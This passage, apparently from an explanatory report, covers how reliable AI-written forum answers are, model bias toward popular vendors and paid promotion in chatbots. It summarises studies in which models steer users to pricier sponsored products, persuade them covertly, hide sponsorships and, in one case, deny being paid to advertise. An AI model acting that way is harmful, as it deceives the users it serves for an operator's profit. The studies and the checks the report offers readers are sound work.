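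The gap narrows when the human answers come from specialists who answer carefully. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a reviewer judged that 16% of a model's answers to real questions about radiation treatment were potentially harmful, compared with 13% of the clinical experts' answers. There were only 50 model answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026, found that raters often judged model answers more complete than physicians' answers, but that physicians matched or beat the models on some specialized questions.

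Human experts did far better in an older comparison. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave GPT-3.5 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023, nearly all about a particular patient. A specialist in clinical pharmacology found factual errors in 55.7% of the chatbot's answers and 17.1% of the centre's. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the error rate for the centre's answers is still relevant. Unlike Reddit replies, those answers were drafted by the centre's staff and approved by a senior physician.

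### Compared with the answer the asker would otherwise get

The case for AI-written answers depends on what askers would get without them. On a public site, they rarely get a specialist's considered reply and may get no reply. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, examined every question on the Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, from 2016 to 2025. In 2025, 31% of questions received no answer, and the median wait for those that did was almost 13 hours.

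The comparisons in the previous sections also tend to favour the humans. Hu and colleagues used accepted answers, and Cornelisse and colleagues used the most upvoted physician's reply, so the model was compared with replies the community had already picked out. An ordinary reply would presumably do worse. Newer models have also overtaken those in the two health forum studies. For a common question about health or software, a current model's answer is probably more accurate than a typical forum reply.

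These test results don't apply directly to an AI-written answer on a forum. In the tests, researchers gave a named, fairly recent model the whole question. The person who pastes an answer into a thread may have used a free or outdated model, summarized the question badly, or cut a warning from the answer. The asker can't tell whether any of this happened.

The other reason is that a forum answer is part of a thread. On a busy site, someone may correct a wrong human answer within the hour, and readers benefit from seeing both. The studies scored single replies, without counting the comments underneath human answers. This advantage shrinks as sites lose members, and it disappears when a thread has no comments.

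### How the kind of question changes the estimate

Models do best on questions that many people have already asked and answered in public. GPT-3.5, for example, correctly answered 55% of the most viewed Stack Overflow questions and 42% of the least viewed. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* tested chatbots on questions about weight-loss surgery, which the researchers chose because chatbots could be expected to answer them correctly. The chatbots scored higher than a group of experts on accuracy and completeness. Under these favourable conditions, 76% of their answers earned the top mark for being both accurate and comprehensive, and some of the rest were accurate but incomplete.

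AI-written answers are less likely to be right about recent changes. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 53% of questions from before ChatGPT's release and 42% of later ones. Retrieval should have narrowed that gap a good deal, but the model has to find the right page. In the conjecture test, published work had already settled six of the problems, and the model identified only one of them as settled.

New laws are both recent and detailed. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested eight systems on questions about the EU's AI Act and found that correctness tended to fall as questions got harder. This link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how many points a correct answer had to contain. Perhaps the harder questions were mostly those that required more points, as the qⁿ formula would suggest. If so, an answer about one deadline would be much more likely to be right than a list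 of everything a company must do.

AI-written answers to local questions can be good when the question supplies the local facts. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, from July 2026, used case descriptions written in Kenya. Clinicians there averaged 2.76 for accuracy and expert knowledge, while every model scored above 4.25. The best model, OpenAI's o3, also scored higher than the clinicians for considering regional, cultural and practical conditions, 4.86 to 4.33.

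A forum post seldom contains as much detail as a written case. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a kidney patient asking "Can I eat bananas?" The right answer depends on the type of dialysis, the patient's potassium level and how much kidney function remains, and a general recommendation to eat more fruit could be dangerous. A good answerer would ask for those facts first. If an answer to a personal question neither asks for the missing facts nor says how they would change the advice, it's a guess based on an average person. An AI can also lack the deciding fact when the question is about planning permission or bus times in a small town, because that fact may be on one council web page that the model never fetched.

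Accuracy studies can't help much with questions about experience, such as whether a particular laptop's hinge lasts, because there is no correct answer to compare against. Someone who asks this wants to hear from owners. A model can only summarize what owners have written, which is useful if it names the posts it used.

### What votes and acceptance add

Most readers rely on a high score or the tick that marks an answer as accepted. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, tested how well acceptance agrees with independent judgement. They paid people who work in information technology to compare two answers to each of a set of Stack Overflow questions, with the answerers' names, the votes and the acceptance mark hidden. Up to ten people judged each question. On the 184 questions that remained after quality checks,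 the judges preferred the accepted answer 66% of the time.

Acceptance is only weak evidence that an answer is right, since tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. With 184 questions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 59% to 73%. If exactly one of two answers were right and the judges always picked it, learning that the asker had accepted an answer would raise its chance of being right from 50% to 66%. The judges weren't that reliable, since they often disagreed with one another (their agreement score was 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Some of the mismatches must also come from pairs in which both answers worked and the choice was a matter of taste. The asker also had the advantage of being able to try the answer.

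For comparison, a small 2024 model, Llama 3 8B, agreed with the judges on 76% of the 104 questions for which it gave consistent rankings, though those may have been the easier ones. Still, on short everyday questions, a second opinion from a different model may be as useful as the tick.

The lack of an accepted answer is even less informative. An answer is accepted only if the asker comes back to mark it, and newcomers often don't. In the Ethereum record, the acceptance rate was 19.8% for askers with a reputation below 10 and 66.8% for those with 10,000 or more, a gap of 47 points. The gap between the best and worst served of the 22 topics was 17 points. Abdelaziz treats acceptance as a sign of community approval, not of correctness or security.

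Accepted answers are also becoming rarer. In 2016, askers on the Ethereum site accepted an answer to about 52% of all questions, including unanswered ones. In 2025 they did so for about 24%, or roughly 212 of 873. Changes in the topics people asked about explain almost none of the fall, but a shift toward newer askers may explain up to 59% of the drop after 2022. A reader who trusts only accepted answers will therefore find fewer and fewer to trust, and will miss many good answers to beginners' questions.

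Votes come from more people than acceptance does, but an author's reputation can sway voters. Amendola and colleagues cite earlier research in which users were more likely to upvote people with high reputations regardless of what they wrote. A respected member who starts pasting in AI-written answers could benefit from this bias for a long time. The preferences recorded by Kabir and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues suggest that readers may also reward clear, complete prose. None of these studies measured how much this inflates the votes on AI-written answers. A comment such as "worked on version 5.2, but only after a restart" is better evidence than a dozen upvotes, because it shows that somebody tried the answer and under what conditions.

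### Expected reliability by type of question

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. They assume that a current leading model received the full question. An answer of unknown origin deserves a somewhat lower estimate. Different parts of one answer can fall under different rows. In the Vendor A reply, for example, the explanation of why locked backups resist ransomware is well documented, the $40 price may have changed, the fit with the office's file server depends on local facts, and the story about "our own office" is a claim of experience.

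| Type of question | Expected reliability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common and well documented | High, and often better than a typical forum reply | Cornelisse and colleagues: over 90% of ratings called the models' health replies accurate. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*: 76% of answers earned the top mark |
| Programming problem with the code supplied | Fairly high for the main fix, with surplus alternatives to sort through | Hu and colleagues: 7.7% missed the accepted answer entirely and 41.3% covered part of it, which isn't an error rate |
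| Dangers the asker didn't mention | Low in models from 2023 and 2024, uncertain in current ones | Sajadi and colleagues: warnings in 12.6% to 40% of cases |
| Recent products, laws or findings | Moderate with retrieval, low without it | Kabir and colleagues: 42% correct on newer questions against 53% on older ones, with GPT-3.5. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*: the model knew of one published solution in six |
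| Local or personal circumstances | High if the question includes the deciding facts, low if it leaves them out | *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*: models outscored Kenyan clinicians on written cases. Hwang and colleagues: diet advice for kidney patients was the weakest area |
| First-hand experience | No value as testimony, some value as a summary of named posts | No accuracy scores, because there is no correct answer to mark against |
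| Unsolved for years | Low, though rising with newer models | Nie and colleagues: 10 correct out of 91 checked, with 2025 models. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*: 9 of 92 open conjectures solved |

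## Checking for a vendor preference that nobody paid for

A vendor preference comes from a model's training, and researchers can measure it by collecting thousands of answers. Someone with only one answer can still run a few checks, but these give weaker evidence.

### How a model comes to favour some suppliers

Some companies appear in training text far more often than others. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models recall names in proportion to how often the training text contains them, and recall rare names poorly. The same seems to be true of software. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites an argument that models writing code choose widely adopted libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job.

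The wording of a prompt can also affect which product a model names. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, gave unfinished sentences to Tulu, an openly published model, when it had been trained only to continue text. Tulu completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. It had apparently learned which browser people mention separately from which one they praise.

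Parikh also questioned 102 finished models about 42 kinds of product. Most named Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but they most often chose Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 of the 42 categories.

Much of this difference appeared during preference optimization, a late stage of training in which a model learns which of two answers is better. In three open models, this stage raised the chance of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training examples hardly mentioned brands, and in the 260,000 pairs of answers used for one model, the better answer named the favoured brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models used to judge the answers passed on their own preferences, but this is unproven.

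A company's model may favor that company's products in some categories but not others. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their recommendations for AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

### Services in generated code

Vendor preference matters in programming answers because a person who copies the code also adopts the services it uses. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave 17,014 prompts to seven models in use in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The prompts covered 30 kinds of task that need outside software or services, such as recognizing speech or sending email.

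For code written from scratch, they measured concentration with the Gini index. It is 0 when a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. With n providers sorted from least to most used, and xᵢ the number of times the model used provider i, the index is

Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

Suppose a model uses four providers 1, 2, 3 and 4 times and a fifth 90 times. The top of the fraction is (−4 × 1) + (−2 × 2) + (0 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (4 × 90) = 360. The bottom is 5 providers × 100 uses = 500, so the index is 0.72. If one provider had all 100 uses, the index would be 0.80, the highest possible with five providers.

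The seven models had a median index of 0.80 across the tasks. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition answers, for an index of 0.94.

A high index doesn't prove that a preference is unwarranted, since real markets aren't evenly divided either. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the answers for cloud hosting with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the market and appeared in just over 30% of the models' code, while Microsoft's Azure had 23% and appeared in 2%. However, the prompts asked for "open-source services", which may have put some commercial products at a disadvantage.

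Favouring a familiar library can also be justified. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that a model can write much better code for one library than for a rival with similar functions. An asker may be better off with the library the model handles well, even if this makes it harder for a new library to compete.

Replacing a service that the asker has already chosen is harder to defend. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition tool. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service instead. To find out how common this was, the team calculated a modification ratio:

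answers that replaced the original service / all answers to prompts containing code × 100%

The models replaced the service in 11,582 of 571,057 answers, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was highest for debugging code or translating it into another programming language, and only 0.3% for adding tests or features. If the 2% rate applied independently to each program, someone who asked for help with ten programs would have about an 18% chance of at least one replacement.

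Some of the replacements may be a side effect of rewriting the program rather than a sign of preference, because the replacement services didn't closely match the ones the models favoured when writing from scratch. Current models may also behave differently. Still, 87% of the participants in the team's user study didn't notice the change. An asker who posted code can check a single answer for this by comparing its imported libraries and web addresses with those in the original code.

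### Popular brands and web search

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) is the largest of these studies of search-based answers outside programming. The researchers put 80 Italian questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question alone and with three different descriptions of the buyer, with web search on and off. Repeating each combination ten times produced 19,200 answers.

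The researchers measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians searched Google for its name. The engines mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The comparison covered only the 1,176 brands that at least one engine had mentioned five times. Including the brands that the engines left out would probably widen the gap.

Web search didn't reduce popular brands' advantage. A brand that people looked up ten times as often appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with search on. One reason may be that the model's memory influences what it searches for. Of the travel brands that GPT mentioned, 45% of the most popular were already in its first search, before it had seen any results, compared with 7% of the least popular. An assistant may also not search at all. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search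 tool and asked it to recommend products in all 42 categories, it never used the tool.

For answers that did involve a search, Monaco and colleagues checked whether the brands appeared in the retrieved pages. They found the name in at least one source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions, 97.3% of Perplexity's and 60.9% of Gemini's. Another 24.9% of Gemini's mentions couldn't be checked because some sources were unreadable, which leaves about 14% with no match. A match is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the page led to the recommendation, because a model that searches for "Vendor A backup" will find pages about Vendor A. Retrieval did have some influence, though, since answers with similar search queries tended to name similar brands.

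To test the effect of names, the researchers gave four models the text of five product pages for each of 24 questions and asked for a ranking. They then changed only the brand and product names on one page. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real names (3.21 on average) than under invented ones (3.65). With an invented product name, the page ranked 0.19 places higher under a little-known real brand than under an invented brand. Replacing the little-known brand with a famous one made no significant further difference.

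Brands benefited from having a name the model recognized, but extra fame didn't help much once the model had been given the page. This suggests that popularity matters more earlier, when the model selects candidate brands.

### When the brand name stops mattering

A known brand can easily lose its advantage when the products differ in other ways. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to choose among ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. When all ten had the same price, ratings and description, the models recommended the real brand in every one of 670 trials. In a separate comparison where an invented brand had clearly better specifications, they chose the real one less than 5% of the time.

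Chu and Hou estimated that, on average across models, an invented brand would win half the time with a rating just 0.075 stars higher or a price 7.3% lower. The models differed widely, though. At the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

These results are encouraging for an asker who can supply comparable facts about several products. They are less relevant to most forum questions, where the model has to recall the products and their qualities. Models can also be misled when the options are close. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created shopping choices in which the second-best product missed just one of the buyer's requirements, then falsely described a weaker product as popular or as coming from a prestigious brand. Leading models often chose the weaker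 product, although they could identify the better one.

Popular brands may also deserve some of their advantage. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. In the invented backup example, a vendor with thousands of customers has probably had its restore process tested many times and may be less likely to close next year. Naming a well-known company is a sensible default when the buyer has said little about what they need.

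The 1.4 to 2.8 figure therefore measures how unequal the recommendations are, not how much of the inequality is unfair. Finding that out would require an independent comparison of the available products for each question, which Monaco and colleagues leave to future work. Parikh's results don't contradict theirs, even though the models often passed over the market leader. Firefox, Aldi and New Balance are smaller than Chrome, Walmart and Nike, but still far better known than most of their competitors.

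### Summaries that make reviews more positive

A model can also favour a product when it summarizes other people's opinions of it. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarize Amazon reviews and news interviews. The summary's overall sentiment differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. The paper also reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary than after the original review.

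According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review and in 52% after reading the original, a difference of 32 percentage points. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, Alessa and colleagues say they used only summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. The test therefore shows that such a mistake can change what people say they would buy, but not that AI summaries usually increase sales.

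These mistakes were uncommon. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, breaks down the results by direction. Each of the four models tested wrongly summarized about 4% of the electronics reviews as positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 7.4% of GPT-3.5's summaries. If 4% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that toned down praise would presumably lower that average.

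Some of the measured changes may not be real, because another model labelled the sentiment, and its labels matched buyers' star ratings only 92% of the time. One reviewer also pointed out that the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. *Soft Deception by Design*, a slide presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, is less reassuring. It reports that AI summaries systematically make reviews sound more positive, most of all where buyers have little reliable information about a product's quality. According to the slides, buyers also tend to rely on summaries in those cases, such as when there are few reviews.

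An asker can check a summary by opening two or three of the reviews and reading them to the end. The models in the study sometimes gave more weight to the beginning of a text, and a reviewer may leave the decisive complaint until last. In one example, a buyer began by praising a tablet but said several paragraphs later that they were returning it.

### Five checks, in order

Each of the following checks involves asking a chatbot the question again. The asker usually doesn't know which model or prompt produced the forum answer, so the results apply most directly to the chatbot being tested. They can give a reason to trust the recommendation less, but they can't show why the forum answer included it.

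The easiest check is to ask again without naming the brand. Instead of "Is Vendor A good for a small office?", someone can describe the six laptops, the 2 TB of drawings, the budget and the worry about ransomware. Details help because, in Monaco and colleagues' study, two of the three descriptions of the buyer significantly weakened the advantage of popular brands. If Vendor A no longer appears, the first answer may have depended on the wording of the question. If it still appears, it may be a good fit or just a name the model tends to recommend.

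The asker can next put the facts about Vendor A and two rivals into a prompt, exchange the names, and see whether the ranking follows the facts or the names. The asker should also change the order of the products, because position explained more of the variation in Chu and Hou's rankings than brand did (6.5% compared with 1.2%). One swap can easily mislead, since the average effect in Monaco and colleagues' test was less than half a place. A distinctive feature may also reveal the real product. When the researchers removed the names from their pages, models could still identify the brand 38% of the time.

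Readers can do a simpler version without a chatbot by replacing "Vendor A" in the answer with a rival's name and rereading it. "Free tools are risky for a business" applies equally to any paid product, so it gives no reason to choose Vendor A over a paid rival. The claim that Vendor A keeps deleted files for 90 days might give one, if the rival keeps them for only 30.

The next check is to ask a different model, preferably one from another company. If the answers disagree, the recommendation depends on which chatbot the poster used. In Zhang and colleagues' email marketing tests, 80.4% of GPT-4o's programs used SMTP, the standard method for sending email, but only 19.7% of Llama 3.1's did. Agreement is less informative, because five chatbots that all recommend Vendor A may have learned from the same web pages or from one another's judgements. Across the 102 models Parikh tested, 60% to 69%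 of answers recommended the same brand in a category, depending on how Parikh worded the request.

Repeating the question gives a better idea of how strong the tendency is. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) collects repeated answers from several models for this purpose. Starting a new conversation for each attempt keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If Vendor A appears in eight of them, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

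The count is more informative if the asker also varies the office's needs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Vendor A is the best choice for a given office, and a model recommends it 90% of the time when it is. If the model also recommends it 75% of the time when it isn't, a recommendation raises the chance from 20% to only 23%. If that false recommendation rate is 10% instead, the chance rises to 69%. The asker can get a rough idea of this rate by asking about offices that Vendor A clearly doesn't suit, such as one with 200 TB of video or one that refuses to pay a subscription. If the vendor keeps appearing in those answers, the model may be biased toward it, but the asker can't tell from the count whether the cause is an unpaid preference, sponsored steering or planted posts that the model has retrieved.

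Finally, a reader can ask for reasons against the recommendation. A general request to be fair isn't much use. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, telling models to answer fairly and objectively didn't significantly reduce the concentration on a few providers. On prompts with existing code, it raised the average rate at which models replaced the original service from about 30% to 44%. (Both rates are high because the researchers deliberately included prompts known to cause replacements.) Asking for several versions with different services lowered the average Gini index, a measure of concentration, from 0.86 to 0.76, and telling the model to keep the original service cut replacements to about 10%.

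For the backup question, a better prompt would be "Name three alternatives, and say when each would suit this office better than Vendor A." A model can produce objections to almost anything, so objections alone don't count against the vendor. The useful ones are specific enough to look up, such as a ransomware lock that is off by default or a plan that doesn't cover file servers.

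## Checking for paid promotion and how often readers notice it

An assistant that keeps recommending the same vendor may have learned to do so in training, or its operator, the company that runs it, may have put this in its standing instructions. Researchers have studied sponsored recommendations by writing such instructions themselves and recording what models recommend and what people then choose.

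### How an operator can promote a product

The simplest method is to show a labelled ad next to an unchanged answer. One program writes the answer and another picks an ad that suits the topic. The reader can see where the ad begins and judge the answer separately.

An operator can also change the order of the products. If an assistant lists five backup services, the one that paid for promotion can come first even though all five descriptions are neutral.

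An instruction to the model is harder to see. Assistants work from a system prompt, text from the operator that the model receives before the user's question and that the user doesn't normally see. A line in it can ask the model to favour certain brands. The chatbot that Tang, Sun and colleagues, in *Ads That Talk Back*, built for an experiment did this automatically:

1. The system works out the topic of the request, such as travel.
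2. It picks a product for that topic, such as Expedia.
3. It builds a profile of the user from the chat, for example a man in his mid-thirties who likes to travel.
4. It gives the model the profile and the product's details, and the model writes an answer that includes the product.

The promotion can be very small. When the task was to build a personal website and the product to promote was LinkedIn, the chatbot wrote ordinary web code with a placeholder link to LinkedIn. A programmer could easily take the link for a normal part of the example.

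Operators could also let advertisers influence the wording more directly. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) proposes a system in which each advertiser has its own model, and an auction merges the advertisers' preferred replies with a neutral one. In its example, someone asks how to learn an instrument online and gets one answer that recommends an advertiser's lessons.

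### Advertising in assistants by late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company's stated rules are in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026):

- Ads are for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. People on the Free plan can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day.
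- Every ad has a "sponsored" label and appears apart from the answer.
- Ads do not influence the answer.
- Ads can't appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics.
- Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but can't see anyone's chats.

These are a company's statements about its own product, and the rule about influence is the hardest one for an outsider to check. Someone could ask the same shopping questions many times on the Free plan and on a plan without ads, then compare the brands in the answers. But if the two plans used different models, the models could explain any difference.

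OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September, announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A person who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* had earlier described an apparent trial of agents that answer questions, recommend products and collect sales leads. Clicking an ad gives the user a clue that the chat is promotional, but someone who later reads a copied reply doesn't have that clue.

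Other companies' assistants carry ads too. In May 2025, Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). Google says it uses both the search query and the generated answer when it serves these ads, and Microsoft says it uses signals from the conversation to make ads in Copilot more relevant (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026, *Monetizing Intelligence*). Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads elsewhere in its apps.

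The experiments below show what similar models do when an operator tells them to persuade people. They aren't evidence that any of these companies gives its assistant that instruction.

### What models do for a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour certain airlines, so a model could put the customer first without disobeying. Each customer had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that no airline's reputation would affect the results.

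Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Customers whose messages suggested a well-off background got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, and poorer ones 49%. In a separate test, where the customer had only enough money for the cheaper flight, the average recommendation rate for the expensive one fell to 21%. The $50 limit in the invented backup question would probably give the asker only partial protection.

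In another experiment, the customer had already picked an airline and wanted to book. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about cost, flight time or stopovers in the replies. But on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship, and 21% concealed the price. Most of the replies that concealed the price came from older or weaker models. A reader could have checked every stated fact in these answers, found them all correct and still missed the promotion.

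Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the system prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials.

Maier and colleagues repeated the basic test on ten openly available models, which recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, it fell from 53% to zero. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side.

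This precaution is easy and useful for someone talking directly to an assistant. It may work less well for an open question, because the researchers had supplied both flights. An assistant answering the backup question has to choose the products for the table, and it could leave out the cheapest.

The same team also tested a harmful product, using the system prompt to instruct ten models to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans. The user described being in financial trouble. The models named a lender or mentioned payday loans in 958 of 1,000 replies. The count included any warnings against such loans, but a manual check suggested that these made up less than 2%.

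### How persuasion changed what people chose

A model that recommends a sponsor's products does buyers little harm if they ignore its advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether people follow such advice. They recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to pick one book, which the participant expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495. Of the books each person saw, the software marked a random fifth as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

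One group used an ordinary search page. Each person in the other four groups talked to one of five models: Qwen3 235b, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5.

| Group | What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put sponsored books among the top results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
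| Chat persuasion | Told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Told the model to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books in a chat instead of search results made little difference, and the gap was small enough to be chance. Instructing the models to persuade raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by another 34 percentage points, with no significant differences among the five models. Concealment made the persuasion less effective, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

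The study provides weaker evidence that people ended up with worse books. Participants could exchange their choice for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, so most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. Steering readers toward a particular novel may do little harm, because one random choice may please them as much as another. The harm could be greater with backup software, since a persuasive answer could lead an office to a product that doesn't cover its file server.

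### Most people noticed nothing

The detection score needs some explanation, since 17.9% isn't the share of people who noticed the promotion. After choosing a book, participants said whether they had seen any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were really sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. The average score for a group is therefore roughly

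share who noticed bias × average accuracy of those who noticed

With open persuasion, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and they were right about 80.1% of the books they named. Multiplying the two gives a score of 17.9%. Perfect accuracy would have raised the score only to 22.3%, so nearly all of the failure came from people not noticing the bias. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% noticed, and their accuracy was 68.0%.

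When the model is promoting a product, people who become suspicious can thus often identify which one. In the two groups without persuasion, the few who reported bias mostly named the wrong books.

Only the labelled group had a particular reason to be on their guard, and Salvi and colleagues had asked participants not to look the books up online. A moderator who already doubts an answer would presumably notice more, but the experiment is a fair test of what an ordinary asker notices when skimming a thread without checking it.

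### What a "Sponsored" label changes

Labels improved detection more than they changed choices. The detection score doubled to 35.1%, while the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points. Given the margins of error, the true change could be anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part in a separate study, about two weeks after the comparison group. Labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who had read a warning and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

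Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the sponsorship label as a fact about the book but did not use it to judge the chatbot's arguments. The models used nearly the same techniques with or without the label, and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Tang and colleagues found that many people don't notice ad disclosures in chatbot answers. They asked 179 people to do everyday tasks, such as planning a weekend trip, with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Some people got no ads, some got undisclosed ads in the answers, and 58 got ads with a disclosure. Of those 58, 30 (51.7%) noticed the disclosure and two clicked on it. With so few participants, the true share of people who notice could be from about 39% to 64%.

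People shown undisclosed ads from GPT-4o rated the advertised products 19.1% more positively than any other group did. Participants also found GPT-4o more helpful with ads than without them. GPT-3.5 was clumsier, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson". Another participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no, so an assistant's denial is poor evidence that its answers contain no paid promotion.

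The ads made the answers only slightly worse, a difference no reader could detect from one answer. Tang and colleagues measured a loss of 2–3% on reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. Tang and Shin (2026) report 3–4% in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, and an earlier version of the paper, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), reports roughly 2% on certain tests.

Disclosing ads can also make users trust the operator less. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the AI as less neutral when it disclosed an ad for a product they had asked about. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted the same ad at four points in answers to 258 conversations and asked people which version they preferred. People tended to prefer versions with less visible ads, and when the ad was labeled, their preference shifted toward placing it at the end. An operator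 who wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to make ads less conspicuous, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

### When someone pastes the answer into a site

All of these experiments tested people who were using an assistant or reading replies they knew came from one. Applying the results to Reddit or Stack Exchange is an inference that the experiments did not test.

If an assistant keeps ads separate from its answers, as OpenAI says ChatGPT does, a person who copies only the answer doesn't copy the ad, and the pasted text is no more promotional than an answer from a plan without ads. If the promotion is in the answer's wording, it is copied into the thread, but a label or warning shown elsewhere in the chat window is not.

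The poster may not know about the promotion either. Among people Salvi's models openly tried to persuade, 78% reported no bias, compared with 85% when the models concealed the attempt. A poster could sincerely deny any connection with Vendor A and still have passed on its advertising. Moderators therefore have good reason to ask which assistant the poster used before accusing anyone of spam.

Persuasion may be weaker on a forum than in a live chat, because the reader can compare other answers, read the comments and search the web, and the text can't adapt to the reader's objections. A forum answer may also be less tailored to the individual, and tailoring was one of the techniques most closely linked with sponsored choices in the book experiment. But if the poster gave the assistant the whole question, the answer may already be tailored to the asker's six laptops and $50 budget. The asker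 may also trust the answer more because it seems to come from a disinterested person.

It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so the 61.2% figure isn't a reliable estimate for forum readers. The experiments also can't show how many forum answers come from assistants instructed to promote something.

### Signs in the text and how much they are worth

The most obvious sign of paid promotion is a word such as "ad" or "sponsored", which Tang and Shin advise looking for even in faint print. Such a word shows that the answer contains promotion, but its absence from a pasted answer is almost no evidence that the answer is free of it.

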